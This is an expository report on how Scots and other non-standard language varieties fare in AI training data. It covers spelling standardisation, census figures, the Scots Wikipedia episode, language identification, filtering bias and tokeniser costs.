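The Scots sentence *I dinnae ken whaur she's gaun* means "I don't know where she's going". Only *ken* ("know") is a different word from its usual English equivalent. *Dinnae* is *do* with the Scots negative ending, which also appears in *isnae* and *cannae*, and *whaur* and *gaun* are the Scots forms of *where* and *going*. The other words and the word order are the same in both languages. An English reader can guess most of the sentence, and an automatic labelling tool can easily mistake it for misspelled English.

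Other Scots sentences differ more from English. Scots has its own plurals, such as *een* (eyes) and *kye* (cows), and separate words for "these" (*thir*) and "those" (*thae*). In some dialects the verb changes with its subject, as in *they say* but *them that says*. *A language or a dialect?*, from Dictionaries of the Scots Language, argues from such features and from the long literary tradition that Scots is a language. It concedes that northern English shares many supposedly Scots words, such as *hame*, *stane* and *bairn*.

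By the tests introduced earlier, Scots is moderately distant from English and was once quite highly developed. It is not autonomous, because most people who speak it do nearly all their serious reading and writing in English. Calling it a language changes its prestige, and perhaps its legal position, but doesn't by itself create more written Scots.

### Ten attempts at a spelling

In 1947 a group of poets, the Makars' Club (*makar* is Scots for "poet"), drew up a Scots Style Sheet, and in 1985 the Scots Language Society published recommendations for writers. According to Smith's *Scots* (2017), both had "at best only limited success". Both competed with spellings writers had designed to show how people speak in a particular place.

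Another attempt began in 1996, when writers and language organisations met in Perth and appointed a committee of nine. According to the Scots Language Centre's *Introduction to Report*, four members eventually disagreed with the others and asked not to be associated with the work. The rest published a report in 1998 but did not present it as definitive. One of them, Andy Eagle, later analysed ten modern attempts in *Written Scots in Scotland and Ulster* (2022) and then proposed his own compromise. The Open University's *Standardisation of Scots* reports that no proposed standard has been adopted, officially or unofficially.

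The main difficulty is choosing what the spelling should show. In the north-east, "where" is *far*. A common spelling such as *whaur* would let people across Scotland read the same text, but it would hide the *f*, one of the best-known features of north-eastern speech. A local spelling would keep the *f* but make the text harder to read elsewhere. Standard languages have the same problem, but schools generally settle it by teaching every child one form. Scots has had no school system, civil service or large publishing industry to establish one.

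The lack of a standard has caused political problems. A note in a later edition of Aitken's *New Scots* (1980) describes the experience of Alasdair Allan, another member of the 1996 committee. He argued for official recognition of Scots in the early years of the new Scottish Parliament, but repeatedly hit a "brick wall" because the language had no accepted written form. This is the circular relationship between recognition and official use that Tamburelli noticed.

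Scots has no fixed spelling, so the small amount of text available to a language model is spread over many forms of each word. If writers choose among three spellings for each of *dinnae*, *whaur* and *gaun*, the example sentence has 27 written versions. Online, people mix traditional Scots spellings with spellings based on English sounds, and Scots grammar with English grammar. The Open University describes such writing as ubiquitous in emails and online conversations, so Scots may have more everyday writers than it has had for centuries. Much of their writing is private, and little of it is explanatory prose from which a model could learn to discuss tax or chemistry in Scots.

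### What the 2022 census counted

In Scotland's 2022 census, 46.2% of people aged 3 and over (2.4 million) reported some skill in Scots, up from 37.7% (1.9 million) in 2011 (Scotland's Census, 2024). The share was highest in Aberdeenshire, at 64.1%, and lowest in Na h-Eileanan Siar (the Western Isles), at 30.7%.

Most of the increase came from people who only understand Scots. Their number rose by around 450,000, to just over 720,000, according to SPICe Spotlight's *Gaelic and Scots in Scotland* (2024), a briefing by the Scottish Parliament's researchers. The number who said they could speak, read and write Scots fell by 50,000, from about 1.2 million.

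Most of the growth was also among people aged 50 and over. This is probably because people who had always understood Scots became more willing to report it, and the form made that easier. It seems unlikely that hundreds of thousands of older adults learned to understand Scots in eleven years. Scotland's Census warns in *Scots language skills* that the question had changed since 2011 and that readers should allow for this when comparing the two censuses.

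Only 0.3% of people, roughly 16,000, gave Scots as their main language. The form had no box for it, so they had to choose "other" and write it in. The number of speakers ranges from 16,000 to 2.4 million depending on who counts as one, and the census did not ask how fluent people were or how often they used the language. The most useful figure for judging the supply of text is the more than one million people who say they can write Scots, though probably few of them write more than messages in it.

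The same briefing exists in Scots. The English version has "However, the number of speakers of a language", and the Scots version in SPICe Spotlight has "Hooaniver, the nummer o speakers o a leid". This shows that official prose can be written in Scots and that a translation can follow the English almost word for word.

### The Scottish Languages Act 2025

Scots had no legislation of its own until the *Scottish Languages Act 2025*, which the Scottish Parliament passed on 17 June 2025 and which received Royal Assent on 31 July. The Act gives Scots official status, but limits that status to the specific duties and powers it sets out.

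Scottish ministers must consult on and publish a strategy for Scots, including its dialects, within 12 months of that section coming into force, and must report on progress every five years. Ministers and public bodies must "have regard to" the strategy in their work. Ministers may also fund projects, commission research and collect data.

Scottish ministers and local education authorities must promote and support Scots education in schools. Ministers must keep the supply of teaching materials under review. When they produce school material in English, they must consider producing it in Scots too, but they may decide not to. An authority may teach in the dialect most relevant to its area. By allowing this, the Scottish Parliament avoided choosing a standard, and any new school texts could well appear in several dialects.

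The Act has taken effect in stages. The Scottish Government's *The Scottish Languages Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2025* (2025) brought into force official status and the powers to fund projects, do research and issue guidance on 30 November 2025, but not the duties to prepare a strategy and promote Scots in schools.

Critics doubt that the Act will change much. *The Scottish Languages Act* (2025), an article in the online magazine Bella Caledonia, calls official status "essentially symbolic" and notes that the Act creates no concrete language rights and no independent commissioner. Scots also has less official support than Gaelic. It has no equivalent of Bòrd na Gàidhlig, the public body for Gaelic. Public bodies do not have to write plans for Scots, and ministers have no specified powers of enforcement. In the final debate a member withdrew an amendment that would have given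 Scots "equal respect" with English, a principle that has applied to Gaelic since 2005.

The criticism seems fair for the Act as it stands, since a minister could consider a Scots version of every textbook, reject them all and still comply. But Bella Caledonia also describes the Act as an important foundation, because Gaelic policy took decades to build. If ministers commission school materials in Scots, the language would gain the modern explanatory prose it has mostly lacked since the seventeenth century.

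### One editor and the Scots Wikipedia

The largest public collection of such prose has been the Scots edition of Wikipedia, which opened in June 2005. In August 2020 it emerged that a single editor, an American teenager who did not speak Scots, had written much of it. Counts of the editor's articles range from at least 20,000 to nearly 23,000. Reports at the time put the share at about a third of the edition, but it would be 36% to 42% of the roughly 55,000 articles the edition had in 2018.

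*Quartz* reporter Nicolás Rivero described the articles as English "with a put-on Scottish accent". Robert McColl Millar, a professor of linguistics and Scottish language at the University of Aberdeen, thought they showed very limited knowledge of Scots, modern or historical. Someone who respells English word by word can get *whaur* ("where") right and still miss *ken* ("know") and most of the grammar.

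Readers had been suspicious of the Scots Wikipedia for years. In 2008 a newspaper's literary editor called it "an absolute parody at worst". In 2014 *Slate* reported that one Wikipedia editor had proposed closing it, thinking it was a practical joke. But such complaints were not a reliable sign of bad Scots, because people who dislike written Scots say much the same about competent writing.

The lack of a standard probably made the problem harder to see. Unfamiliar spellings are normal in Scots and a casual reader has no simple way to check them, whereas a page full of them in French is obviously wrong.

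The teenager apologised. Scots speakers and Wikipedia volunteers reviewed the edition and deleted most of the articles. The edition shrank to about 40,000 articles in 2021 and about 34,000 by November 2026.

### What this did to language models

Wikipedia matters far more to a model's Scots than to its English. English Wikipedia is a small part of the English text available, but for a small language, Wikipedia may be the largest collection of edited prose that developers can download freely. It also comes already labelled by language, and developers who trusted the label on the Scots edition collected a large amount of bad Scots.

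At least one widely used model learned from the Scots Wikipedia. Multilingual BERT, an early language model that Google released in 2018, was trained on the 104 largest Wikipedias, including the Scots one. If all the articles were equally long, the teenager could have written up to about two-fifths of the model's Scots training text, although some of those articles may have been written after Google collected its data. Deleting the articles in 2020 did not change models that had already learned from them, or copies of the edition that developers had saved.

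It is much less clear how far the articles damaged any model's Scots. Researchers could measure this by training two models on data that differs only in whether it includes the teenager's articles, then asking Scots speakers to compare the results without knowing which model wrote what. The warnings in 2020 did not rest on such an experiment. Recent models have also been trained on Scots from poems, song lyrics, web pages and social media, which dilutes the articles' effect. It is reasonable to think that the articles made early models' Scots worse, but a particular mistake by a current chatbot is not evidence of this.

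### When machine translation feeds on itself

One person wrote the Scots articles, but machine translation now lets many people fill a small Wikipedia much faster with text in a language they cannot read. Wikipedia has editions in more than 340 languages, and *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) reported that automatic translations had swamped many of the smaller ones. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations.

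A translation system trained on the little text a language has will make many mistakes, and later systems can learn them. A well-meaning contributor who can't read the language may use the system to translate English Wikipedia articles and publish the results in that language's edition. Developers may then collect that edition as a sample of real writing and train the next system on it. At the middle of the volunteers' estimate, half the articles in the collection are machine-translated. English Wikipedia has many fluent readers to remove such text, but a small edition may have few or none.

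The Greenlandic edition shows that a Wikipedia's size can be a poor guide to its quality. About 57,000 people speak Greenlandic. The edition dates from around 2003, and MIT Technology Review reported that hundreds of contributors had built it up to some 1,500 articles. Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied the language in Copenhagen, took charge about four years before the report. He began by deleting almost everything because he thought the edition had no chance of surviving otherwise.

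The evidence is strongest for the first half of this loop. The African figures are estimates rather than the results of an audit, but they come from volunteers who work on the editions every day and are well placed to make them. Evidence that the bad articles then make later models worse is mostly indirect. Trond Trosterud, a computational linguist at the University of Tromsø who has warned about badly run editions for years, said he found it "hard to imagine it will not have consequences", which is a sensible expert expectation rather than a measurement.

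The further fear that young people will turn away from a language because they meet bad versions of it online is even more speculative. The loop could also weaken as translation systems improve, because the articles people publish with them would contain fewer mistakes and do less harm to the next system. But improvement depends on having some reliable text to begin with, which the worst-affected languages lack.

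### How well models write Scots

There is little published evidence on this question. Dawn Leslie, a linguist at the University of Aberdeen whose doctoral thesis was on perceptions of north-eastern speech, has worked on it directly. In October 2024 she gave a seminar talk, *Scots… ish?*, on generating creative writing in Scots with ChatGPT 4o. The following month, at a conference in Belfast, she presented *ChatGPT – The next Scots Makar?*, whose title continues "probably not".

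The titles suggest that Leslie was not impressed. But the university's records of the two talks contain no results, so they don't show how many texts she generated, who judged them or what was wrong with them. ChatGPT 4o is also an old model, so its performance in 2024 is a poor guide to what current models can do.

In a larger, related study, *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 text by native speakers of ten varieties of English. The models tended to answer in standard English, so they would probably also have drifted towards English when someone wrote to them in Scots, but the study did not set out to test Scots. A model's usual replies also do not show how well it writes Scots when a user asks for it.

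A good test of a model's Scots is hard to design without an agreed spelling. The easiest method is to compare the model's output with a reference text, word by word. If the reference is *I dinnae ken whaur she's gaun*, a model that writes *I dinna ken whar she's gaun* is marked wrong on two of the six words, although both spellings are acceptable Scots. A north-eastern version, *I dinna ken far she's gaan*, is marked wrong on three, and plain English, *I don't know where she's going*, on four. A good sentence in another dialect therefore scores only one word better than a sentence with no Scots in it.

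Human judges avoid this problem but introduce others. A speaker from Glasgow may reject a sentence that is normal in Buchan, and people who grew up being told that city speech was slovenly may mark down an accurate imitation of it. A convincing test would therefore need judges from several regions, each rating text in their own dialect. They would also need to rate human and model writing without knowing which was which, because otherwise a model's low score might reflect a judge's opinion of written Scots in general.

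## How varieties are labelled and filtered when training data is collected

Before a web page in Scots can be used to train a language model, a crawler has to find it, a detector has to label its language, and filters have to accept its style and vocabulary. Developers built these automatic steps to extract clean text in known languages from a huge, messy collection. The steps work best on edited text in a standard variety.

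### English on the web

Many developers build their training data from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly downloads a large sample of the web and gives it away. Common Crawl's October 2026 archive has 2.16 billion pages. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, put English at 42.1% of Common Crawl's pages and Russian second at 6.5%. By their figures, 18.5% of the world's people speak English and 14.3% speak Chinese, which accounts for only 5.6% of the pages.

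Other counts give very different shares. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, while OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* puts it at about 20% of web pages, barely ahead of Chinese. Some of the gap probably comes from counting websites rather than pages. A company site with the same pages in English and four other languages can count as one English website, although only a fifth of its pages are in English. Common Crawl's own figure matters most here because developers download its text.

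In December 2024 Common Crawl acknowledged that its data had "always been biased towards English" and asked for help widening it. Vaughan, an engineer there, later reported that 67 people had contributed over 4,700 addresses of pages in other languages. The crawler can start from each address and may find many more pages.

English can take up an even larger share of the finished training data. The training data for *MrBERT* (2026), a family of multilingual models, contains 6.1 trillion tokens, 67% of them English. Basque has 7 billion tokens, and Nynorsk, the Norwegian standard that goes back to Ivar Aasen, has 0.2 billion, or one for every 19,000 in English. Scots and Bavarian are not listed as separate languages, so any text in them is presumably counted as English or German.

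### What a language code does

The international standard ISO 639-3 gives each language it recognises a three-letter code, such as *eng* for English, *sco* for Scots and *bar* for Bavarian. A code lets a researcher search a data catalogue for Bavarian, count how much of a training set is Bavarian and report a separate test score for it. Platzgummer and colleagues describe a variety without a code as effectively invisible to language technology, but add that a code doesn't guarantee any real support from companies.

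Language codes largely follow the political history of standards, so Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian each have one, but AAVE has none. A longer tag can add a country, as in *en-US* for American English or *fr-CA* for Canadian French, but a country can't distinguish the speech of Glasgow from that of Aberdeen. Researchers often drop even the country. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) needed to compare tools with different labelling schemes, so they cut every label at its first hyphen or underscore, which turned *en-US* into *en*.

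Common Crawl assigns language codes by running Compact Language Detector 2 (CLD2) on each HTML page. CLD2 covers 160 languages and can name up to three per page, so an index entry may read *zho,eng*, for Chinese and English. Common Crawl's published language shares count only the first language named. CLD2 can only give a page in any other variety another language's label or none, and some of the pages labelled English are probably in close relatives of English. In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) advised treating all statistics about languages on the web with caution, because they probably come from very imperfect detectors.

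### One label for each text

Automatic labelling of this kind is called *language identification*. According to *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026), the two broadest public collections of training text use fast, simple detectors for it. FineWeb 2 uses GlotLID, which covers about 2,000 languages, and HPLT uses OpenLID, which covers about 200.

Both detectors work the same way. Each breaks a text into words and short runs of letters, so *whaur* also supplies *wha*, *hau* and *aur*. It then adds together the lists of numbers it learned for these pieces during training, computes a score for every language it can identify, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. It labels the text with the most probable language.

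Because the probabilities have to add up to 100%, a sentence that is good in two languages can't score highly in both. If only A and E in the earlier chain of villages have a written standard and a label, a page from C, in the middle, might come out at 51% A and 49% E. The detector would file it under A, and nothing in the collection would show that it came from somewhere in between.

Developers often set a minimum probability as well. In *about language distribution*, a maker of one public dataset told Leon-Leee that they had discarded Common Crawl pages that the detector scored below 0.65 for English. Under such a rule, a page in light Scots that scores 0.70 would be included as English, while a page in broader Scots that scores 0.60 would be discarded.

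People also have trouble assigning single labels. Over eighty annotators, mostly native speakers, labelled web text for CommonLID, and some lines received two labels, such as Arabic and Egyptian Arabic. The researchers could not reconcile these labels and kept both. A Norwegian speaker who rechecked a Nynorsk test set for Fedorova and colleagues found that 40% of the samples were also valid in Bokmål, the other Norwegian standard.

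Tichý and Libovický (2026), in *CHALIS*, tested how detectors handle sentences like these. They chose four pairs of *cousin languages*, closely related languages that detectors easily confuse and that usually differ in how much text they have. For each pair, they took the 10,000 most frequent words in each language and looked for sentences made up entirely of words on both lists (2,339 words for Czech and Slovak). Native speakers or advanced students then marked which sentences were correct in their language. *Je to obrovský problém*, "it is a huge problem", is correct in both Czech and Slovak.

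The table shows how four detectors labelled sentences that were valid in both languages of a pair. Each cell gives the percentage labelled as the first language, then the percentage labelled as the second. Any remainder was labelled as other languages.

| Detector | Czech / Slovak | Spanish / Catalan | Portuguese / Galician | Norwegian / Danish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | 38 / 62 | 76 / 15 | 85 / 15 | 56 / 43 |
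| OpenLID | 91 / 9 | 72 / 1 | 68 / 31 | 67 / 29 |
| GlotLID | 83 / 17 | 81 / 12 | 97 / 2 | 57 / 43 |
| GCLD3 | 71 / 21 | 55 / 34 | 50 / 47 | 44 / 50 |

The language detector GlotLID labelled 97% of the sentences valid in both Portuguese and Galician as Portuguese and 2% as Galician. OpenLID labelled 91% of those valid in both Czech and Slovak as Czech, but FastText favoured Slovak, so detectors do not always favour the language with more text. GCLD3 came closest to an even split on three of the four language pairs, though it was generally less accurate on sentences valid in only one language.

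A sentence that is correct in both Portuguese and Galician can be labelled as either without error. Portuguese has about 250 million speakers and Galician about 3 million, so such a sentence probably came from a Portuguese speaker, and labelling it Portuguese is reasonable. But a Galician collection filtered this way loses nearly every sentence that the two languages share and keeps the sentences that look least like Portuguese. A model trained on it would represent the two languages as more different than they are.

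The effect is probably weaker for whole web pages, because the test sentences averaged only six to eight words and longer text gives the detector more evidence. But it may be stronger for varieties without an official spelling, since all eight languages tested have one. Detectors can fail completely on unfamiliar writing. When Tichý and Libovický converted text in Russian, Ukrainian and three other languages from Cyrillic into Latin letters, FastText, OpenLID and GlotLID identified none of it correctly.

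### How English swamps its relatives

Even a very accurate detector can produce a mostly mislabelled collection if the variety is rare. Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 pages in Scots and 1,000,000 in English, and the detector finds 95% of the Scots pages and mislabels only 0.5% of the English ones as Scots. The resulting "Scots" collection has 950 Scots pages and 5,000 English ones, so only 16% of it is Scots.

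A standard test with 1,000 pages in each language would not reveal the problem. The same detector would find 950 of the Scots pages and mislabel only 5 English pages as Scots, so over 99% of the pages it collected would be Scots. To collect a set of pages from the crawl that was 90% Scots, the detector could mislabel only about 105 of the million English pages.

The share of a collection that really is in the intended language is its *precision*. The share of the language's pages that the detector finds is its *recall*, or coverage. Caswell and colleagues give the general formula:

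precision = *xr* / (*xr* + (1 − *x*)*f*)

Here *x* is the language's share of all the text, *r* is the detector's recall and *f* is the proportion of other text that it mislabels as this language. When *x* is tiny, *f* must be even smaller for most of the collected text to be in the language. In the paper's example, a language has 10,000 pages out of 100 billion, and the detector has 99% recall and mislabels 0.01% of everything else. Less than 0.1% of the resulting collection is in the language.

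Caswell and colleagues at Google trained detectors for up to 1,629 languages that did well on test sentences. But when people checked the text that such detectors had collected from the web, they found that for many less common languages only around 5% of it was in the right language. Half the text labelled as Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, consisted of English sentences that contained the word *essay* at least three times, because the letter sequences in that word are common in Oromo. A clean collection of Nigerian Pidgin was exceedingly difficult to build because Pidgin looks so much like English and English is so common.

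Other developers had released similar collections without such checks. In 2022 Kreutzer and colleagues published an audit of 205 single-language collections from five public datasets. According to Tichý and Libovický's summary, over 8% of the samples were in the wrong language and a further 10% were not language at all. Confusing a language with a better-resourced related language was among the most frequent errors.

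Detectors have improved since then, but web text is still hard for them. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tested eight detectors on 373,230 lines of web text in 109 varieties. GlotLID's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number out of 100, was 94.2 on FLORES+, a set of professionally translated sentences, and 60.4 on the web text. Some of that drop comes from varieties GlotLID doesn't cover, which count as zero, but it still scored only 68.6 on the 96 it does cover.

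Those scores may overstate the detectors' accuracy. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing detectors to find pages for the annotators, because rare languages are too hard to find by reading random web pages. The test therefore excluded any text that no detector recognised. They also removed lines that another program classified as English, but exempted Nigerian Pidgin and four other languages because the program made too many mistakes on them.

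In the same study, GPT-5, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2025, scored 70.3 over 1,351 languages, while GlotLID scored 90.0. Current models may well do better, but running one over billions of pages would cost far more than running a simple detector. *CommonLID Update* (Burchell, 2026) announced a public leaderboard that compares nine detectors.

### Precision or coverage

Collectors can remove mislabelled pages by keeping only those on which two detectors agree. In the Scots example, if a second detector had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, both would label about 903 Scots pages and 25 English pages as Scots, and precision would rise from 16% to 97%. But detectors often learn from similar text and make mistakes on the same words. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's 5,000 mistakes, precision reaches only about 27%.

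Fedorova and colleagues tested the effect of keeping only text that two language detectors, GlotLID and the newest version of OpenLID, label the same way. The test set had 4,744 samples in Ligurian, Venetian and Friulian, three regional languages of northern Italy. The detectors had precision of 97.6% and 96.5% when used separately, and requiring agreement raised it to 98.5%. Coverage fell from around 75% to 69%, with nearly all of the loss in Venetian. The rule removed 45% of the Venetian samples and left the numbers for the other two languages roughly unchanged.

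The rule did worse on Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian Twitter posts, where the two detectors never agreed, so it would have kept none of them. Fedorova and colleagues still used the rule to build version 4.0 of HPLT because it let in the least text in the wrong language on every general test. They advise caution with particular groups of languages.

A language detector's set of labels can harm a dataset as much as its error rate. The previous version of OpenLID had a label for Serbian only in Cyrillic, although many Serbs write in Latin letters. It labelled Serbian text in Latin letters as Bosnian or Croatian, and half of the text labelled Bosnian in HPLT 3.0 turned out to be Serbian. Fedorova and colleagues fixed this by adding a label for Serbian in Latin letters. For Arabic, they merged eight varieties, including Egyptian and Moroccan, into one label because the detector kept confusing them.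 The merged label is more reliable, but users can't pick out Egyptian text with it.

Some language detectors also have a label for things that are not language, such as computer code and broken characters, and some non-standard writing now gets this label. In transcripts of parliamentary debates, the texts labelled "not a language" were often long and colloquial, with little punctuation. Fedorova and colleagues examined 50 Croatian samples for which the combined detectors output none of the three languages, and attributed 64% of the errors to this kind of syntax. The speakers were members of parliament on the record, so detectors would probably do worse on a teenager's messages in dialect.

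Better detectors will not solve all of this, because people choose the labels on the reference texts and can get them wrong. Fedorova and colleagues found that four of the seven texts in a standard Occitan test set were in Francoprovençal, a neighbouring language for which OpenLID had no label. The old OpenLID had labelled 31% of the set as Ligurian, which until then had looked like a plain mistake.

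### Filters for quality

A correctly labelled page must still pass quality filters. The simplest apply fixed rules, such as how many words a page must have or how often it may repeat itself. Thresholds that suit one language can be wrong for another. *DCAD-2000* (2025) points out that average word counts vary a great deal between languages and datasets. Tuning thresholds separately for the more than 1,000 languages in FineWeb 2 took a lot of computing. But a threshold for each label doesn't help a variety that shares its label with a standard language, since the standard supplies most of the text and so determines the threshold.

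Other filters learn to judge quality from examples. For GPT-3, its 2020 language model, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish a reference set, which included Wikipedia and books, from ordinary web pages, and favoured the web pages that most resembled the reference set. The procedure makes no explicit reference to dialect, but if *dinnae* is much rarer in the reference set than on ordinary pages, the word will lower a page's quality score, however good the page is.

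In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt that classifier and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. It was more likely to rate an article as high quality if the school was large and in a wealthy, educated and urban area. Its ratings did not correspond to whether news was factual or whether literature had won acclaim. These results are good evidence that the classifier measured resemblance to a certain kind of writing, but weaker evidence about dialect, because student journalists mostly try to write standard English, and schools differ in their topics as well as their language.

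### Lists of forbidden words

Safety filters remove hateful, pornographic or otherwise harmful text. The crudest ones use a list of words and drop any page that contains one. Google's researchers used such a list for C4, an early and widely used collection of English web text. This method can't account for who is writing or why. In AAVE, and by now in much informal American English, *-ass* can simply strengthen an adjective, as in *a long-ass line*. A filter whose list contains *ass* would remove a harmless page that used this phrase.

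Dodge and colleagues measured the effect in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). They estimated each page's dialect automatically and found that the word list had removed 42% of the pages that looked most like African American English, compared with 6.2% of those that looked most like white American English. The dialect estimates were rough because the software was trained on tweets, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the text left in C4 leaned heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news.

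Some developers replaced word lists with classifiers that score a whole text for toxicity. The classifiers are trained on people's ratings, so they can pick up the raters' stereotypes about speakers.

A June 2026 audit suggests that the old problems persist, although it examined mentions of groups of people, not dialect. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran English sentences from Common Crawl through four filters: two word lists, including the sexual vocabulary list behind C4, and two classifiers. They also ran three *guardrails*, models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs while people use it.

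The main comparison covered sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the rates are much higher than for ordinary web text. The C4 list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people, as well as 61.4% of mentions of women and 47.3% of mentions of men. All three guardrails showed gaps in the same direction. Another list, of slurs, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often because it contains no vocabulary specific to transgender people.

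Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged. The share of harmless text among everything the filters remove could be much lower, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and these are likely to be borderline. The figure is also less reliable because the two students agreed with each other only moderately after correcting for chance.

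For speakers of non-standard varieties, the audit is mainly useful as a warning about method. Its approach could easily be applied to these varieties by running the same content in SAE and in AAVE through each filter and comparing how often each version passes. Dodge and colleagues could not separate form from content in this way, because people writing in different dialects also write about different things.

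### The case for filtering

Without filters, small languages would often have no usable collection. Caswell and colleagues started with web collections in which, for the median language, only 5.5% of the text was in the right language. A better language detector and filters based on word lists raised that to 71.2%. This gave them at least 100,000 fairly clean sentences in each of more than 500 languages. In this case word lists helped the rare languages because they were used to find text to keep rather than text to remove.

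As with the Scots Wikipedia, bad text also does more harm where there is little good text to offset it. A model trained on a Scots collection that is 84% English would learn to treat Scots as English with an occasional unusual word.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes that popular training collections do contain material that safety filters target, including toxic language and personal details such as email addresses. Stranisci and colleagues cite research in which filtering out toxic text made models produce less unsafe output but somewhat lowered their scores on other tests. Their own audit also found that filters let harmful text through. A single guardrail flagged 2,948 sentences as toxic or demeaning that all four filters had passed. The same filters can therefore remove some harmless text and miss some harmful text, and loosening them across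 the board would fix only the first error.

The fewer pages a variety has, the more it loses when a filter wrongly rejects one. If filters threw out nine-tenths of the English in MrBERT's data, about 410 billion tokens would remain, still more than for any other language on the list except Spanish. The same cut would leave Nynorsk with about 21 million. Developers can therefore filter English very strictly and lose little. Equally strict filters make sense for a small variety only if the rejected pages are bad, and somebody who reads the variety has to check that.

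## How models split and learn text in non-standard varieties

After developers collect and filter their text, a program called a *tokeniser* splits it into tokens. The tokeniser's list of tokens comes from an earlier sample of text. If a variety was rare in that sample, the tokeniser keeps splitting its words into fragments even if developers later add much more of it to the training data.

### How a tokeniser gets its list

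*Byte-pair encoding* repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols. It began as a way to compress files, and most current language models use it. Suppose a tiny sample contains *going* 100 times, *building* 90 times, *build* 40 times and *buildin'* twice. The most frequent pair is *i* followed by *n*, which occurs 192 times, so *in* becomes the first new token.

| Step | Pieces joined | Occurrences | Result |
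|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *i* + *n* | 192 | *in* |
| 2 | *in* + *g* | 190 | *ing* |
| 3–6 | *b*, *u*, *i*, *l* and *d*, in four joins | 132 | *build* |
| 7–8 | *g*, *o* and *ing*, in two joins | 100 | *going* |
| 9 | *build* + *ing* | 90 | *building* |

If the list has room for only nine new tokens, the procedure stops there. *Building* is then a single token, while *buildin'* is still split into *build*, *in* and the apostrophe. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) uses the same split as an illustration, though real tokenisers may divide the word differently.

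The procedure has no rule about correct spelling. It gave *building* a token because the word was 45 times as common as *buildin'*, and it would split a rare standard word too. But a variety without an agreed spelling has an extra problem, because a word's uses are divided among several spellings. If a longer list had room for every join that occurs at least 80 times, a Scots word that occurs 90 times in one spelling would become a single token. If writers divided those 90 uses equally among *dinnae*, *dinna* and *dinny*, the last join needed to complete any of these spellings would occur at most 60 times, so all three would stay split.

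In an example from Platzgummer and colleagues, the tokeniser of BERT's English version splits the English word *tokenization* into the meaningful parts *token* and *ization*, but splits the Irish equivalent, *ionchomharthú*, into *ion*, *cho*, *m*, *hart* and *hú*. The actual parts of the Irish word are *ion*, *chomh*, *arth* and *ú*, so the tokeniser separates the letters of *mh* and *th*, each of which spells a single sound. This tokeniser was made for English, but Platzgummer and colleagues report similar results with newer ones.

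Splitting a word does less damage when the pieces are meaningful. The pieces of *buildin'* include *build*, which connects the word to *building*, whereas *hart* gives no clue to the meaning of the Irish word. Platzgummer and colleagues also cite research on closely related varieties in which models did worse the more words the tokeniser split. That doesn't prove splitting caused the poor results, because a variety that is rare in the tokeniser's sample is usually rare in the training data too.

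### What extra tokens cost

The usual measure of splitting is *fertility*, the number of tokens in a text divided by the number of words. Suppose a standard variety has a fertility of 1.3 and a dialect has 1.95. Ten million words then come to 13 million tokens in the standard and 19.5 million in the dialect. Providers usually charge by the token, so at €2 per million tokens the dialect text costs €39 instead of €26. Dialect text also takes up more of the *context window*, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. A window of 130,000 tokens holds 100,000 words of the standard but only about 67,000 of the dialect.

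Differences between languages can be larger than this. According to 2023 figures that Platzgummer and colleagues cite, processing the same content costs two to three times as much in most languages as in English, and up to five times as much in some that use other scripts, such as Arabic. The gaps are probably smaller now, because developers have since given tokenisers much longer lists of tokens.

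Differences within English are small by comparison. Yang ran seven tokenisers, from GPT-2's to GPT-5's, on tweets in AAVE and on versions people had rewritten in SAE. The AAVE versions needed 0.07 more tokens per word on average. If SAE has a fertility of 1.3, AAVE's is 1.37, which raises the €26 bill to €27.40 and reduces the window's capacity to about 95,000 words. The extra cost matters to a company processing millions of messages, but most users would never notice it.

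Fertility can also mislead when two varieties use different numbers of words. A tokeniser might split *I'm going to* into four tokens and *Imma* into two. *Imma* then has the higher fertility, at 2 tokens per word instead of 1.33, but expresses the same meaning in half as many tokens. The total token count in matched texts is therefore a better guide to price.

Yang made that comparison too, using MultiVALUE, a collection in which a program applies grammatical rules to turn SAE texts into other varieties. The Appalachian, AAVE and Chicano versions typically had more tokens than the SAE originals, while the Indian and Singaporean versions had fewer. The order of the five varieties was the same for all seven tokenisers. The Indian and Singaporean texts are probably shorter because speakers of both varieties can leave out articles and other small words, and the rules imitate this.

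Yang also points out that the ranking loosely follows household income in the United States. Groups associated with the three more demanding varieties earn less than the national median, and those associated with the two less demanding ones earn more. This is most likely a coincidence, since there are only five varieties and income has no obvious effect on whether a variety drops articles.

### Reading one character at a time

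If splitting words differently causes wrong answers, splitting both varieties the same way should reduce the errors. Yang tested this on nine post-trained models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The models' token lists include single characters, so Yang could enter each question one character at a time without changing the model. In this form, *building* and *buildin'* are both eight tokens long.

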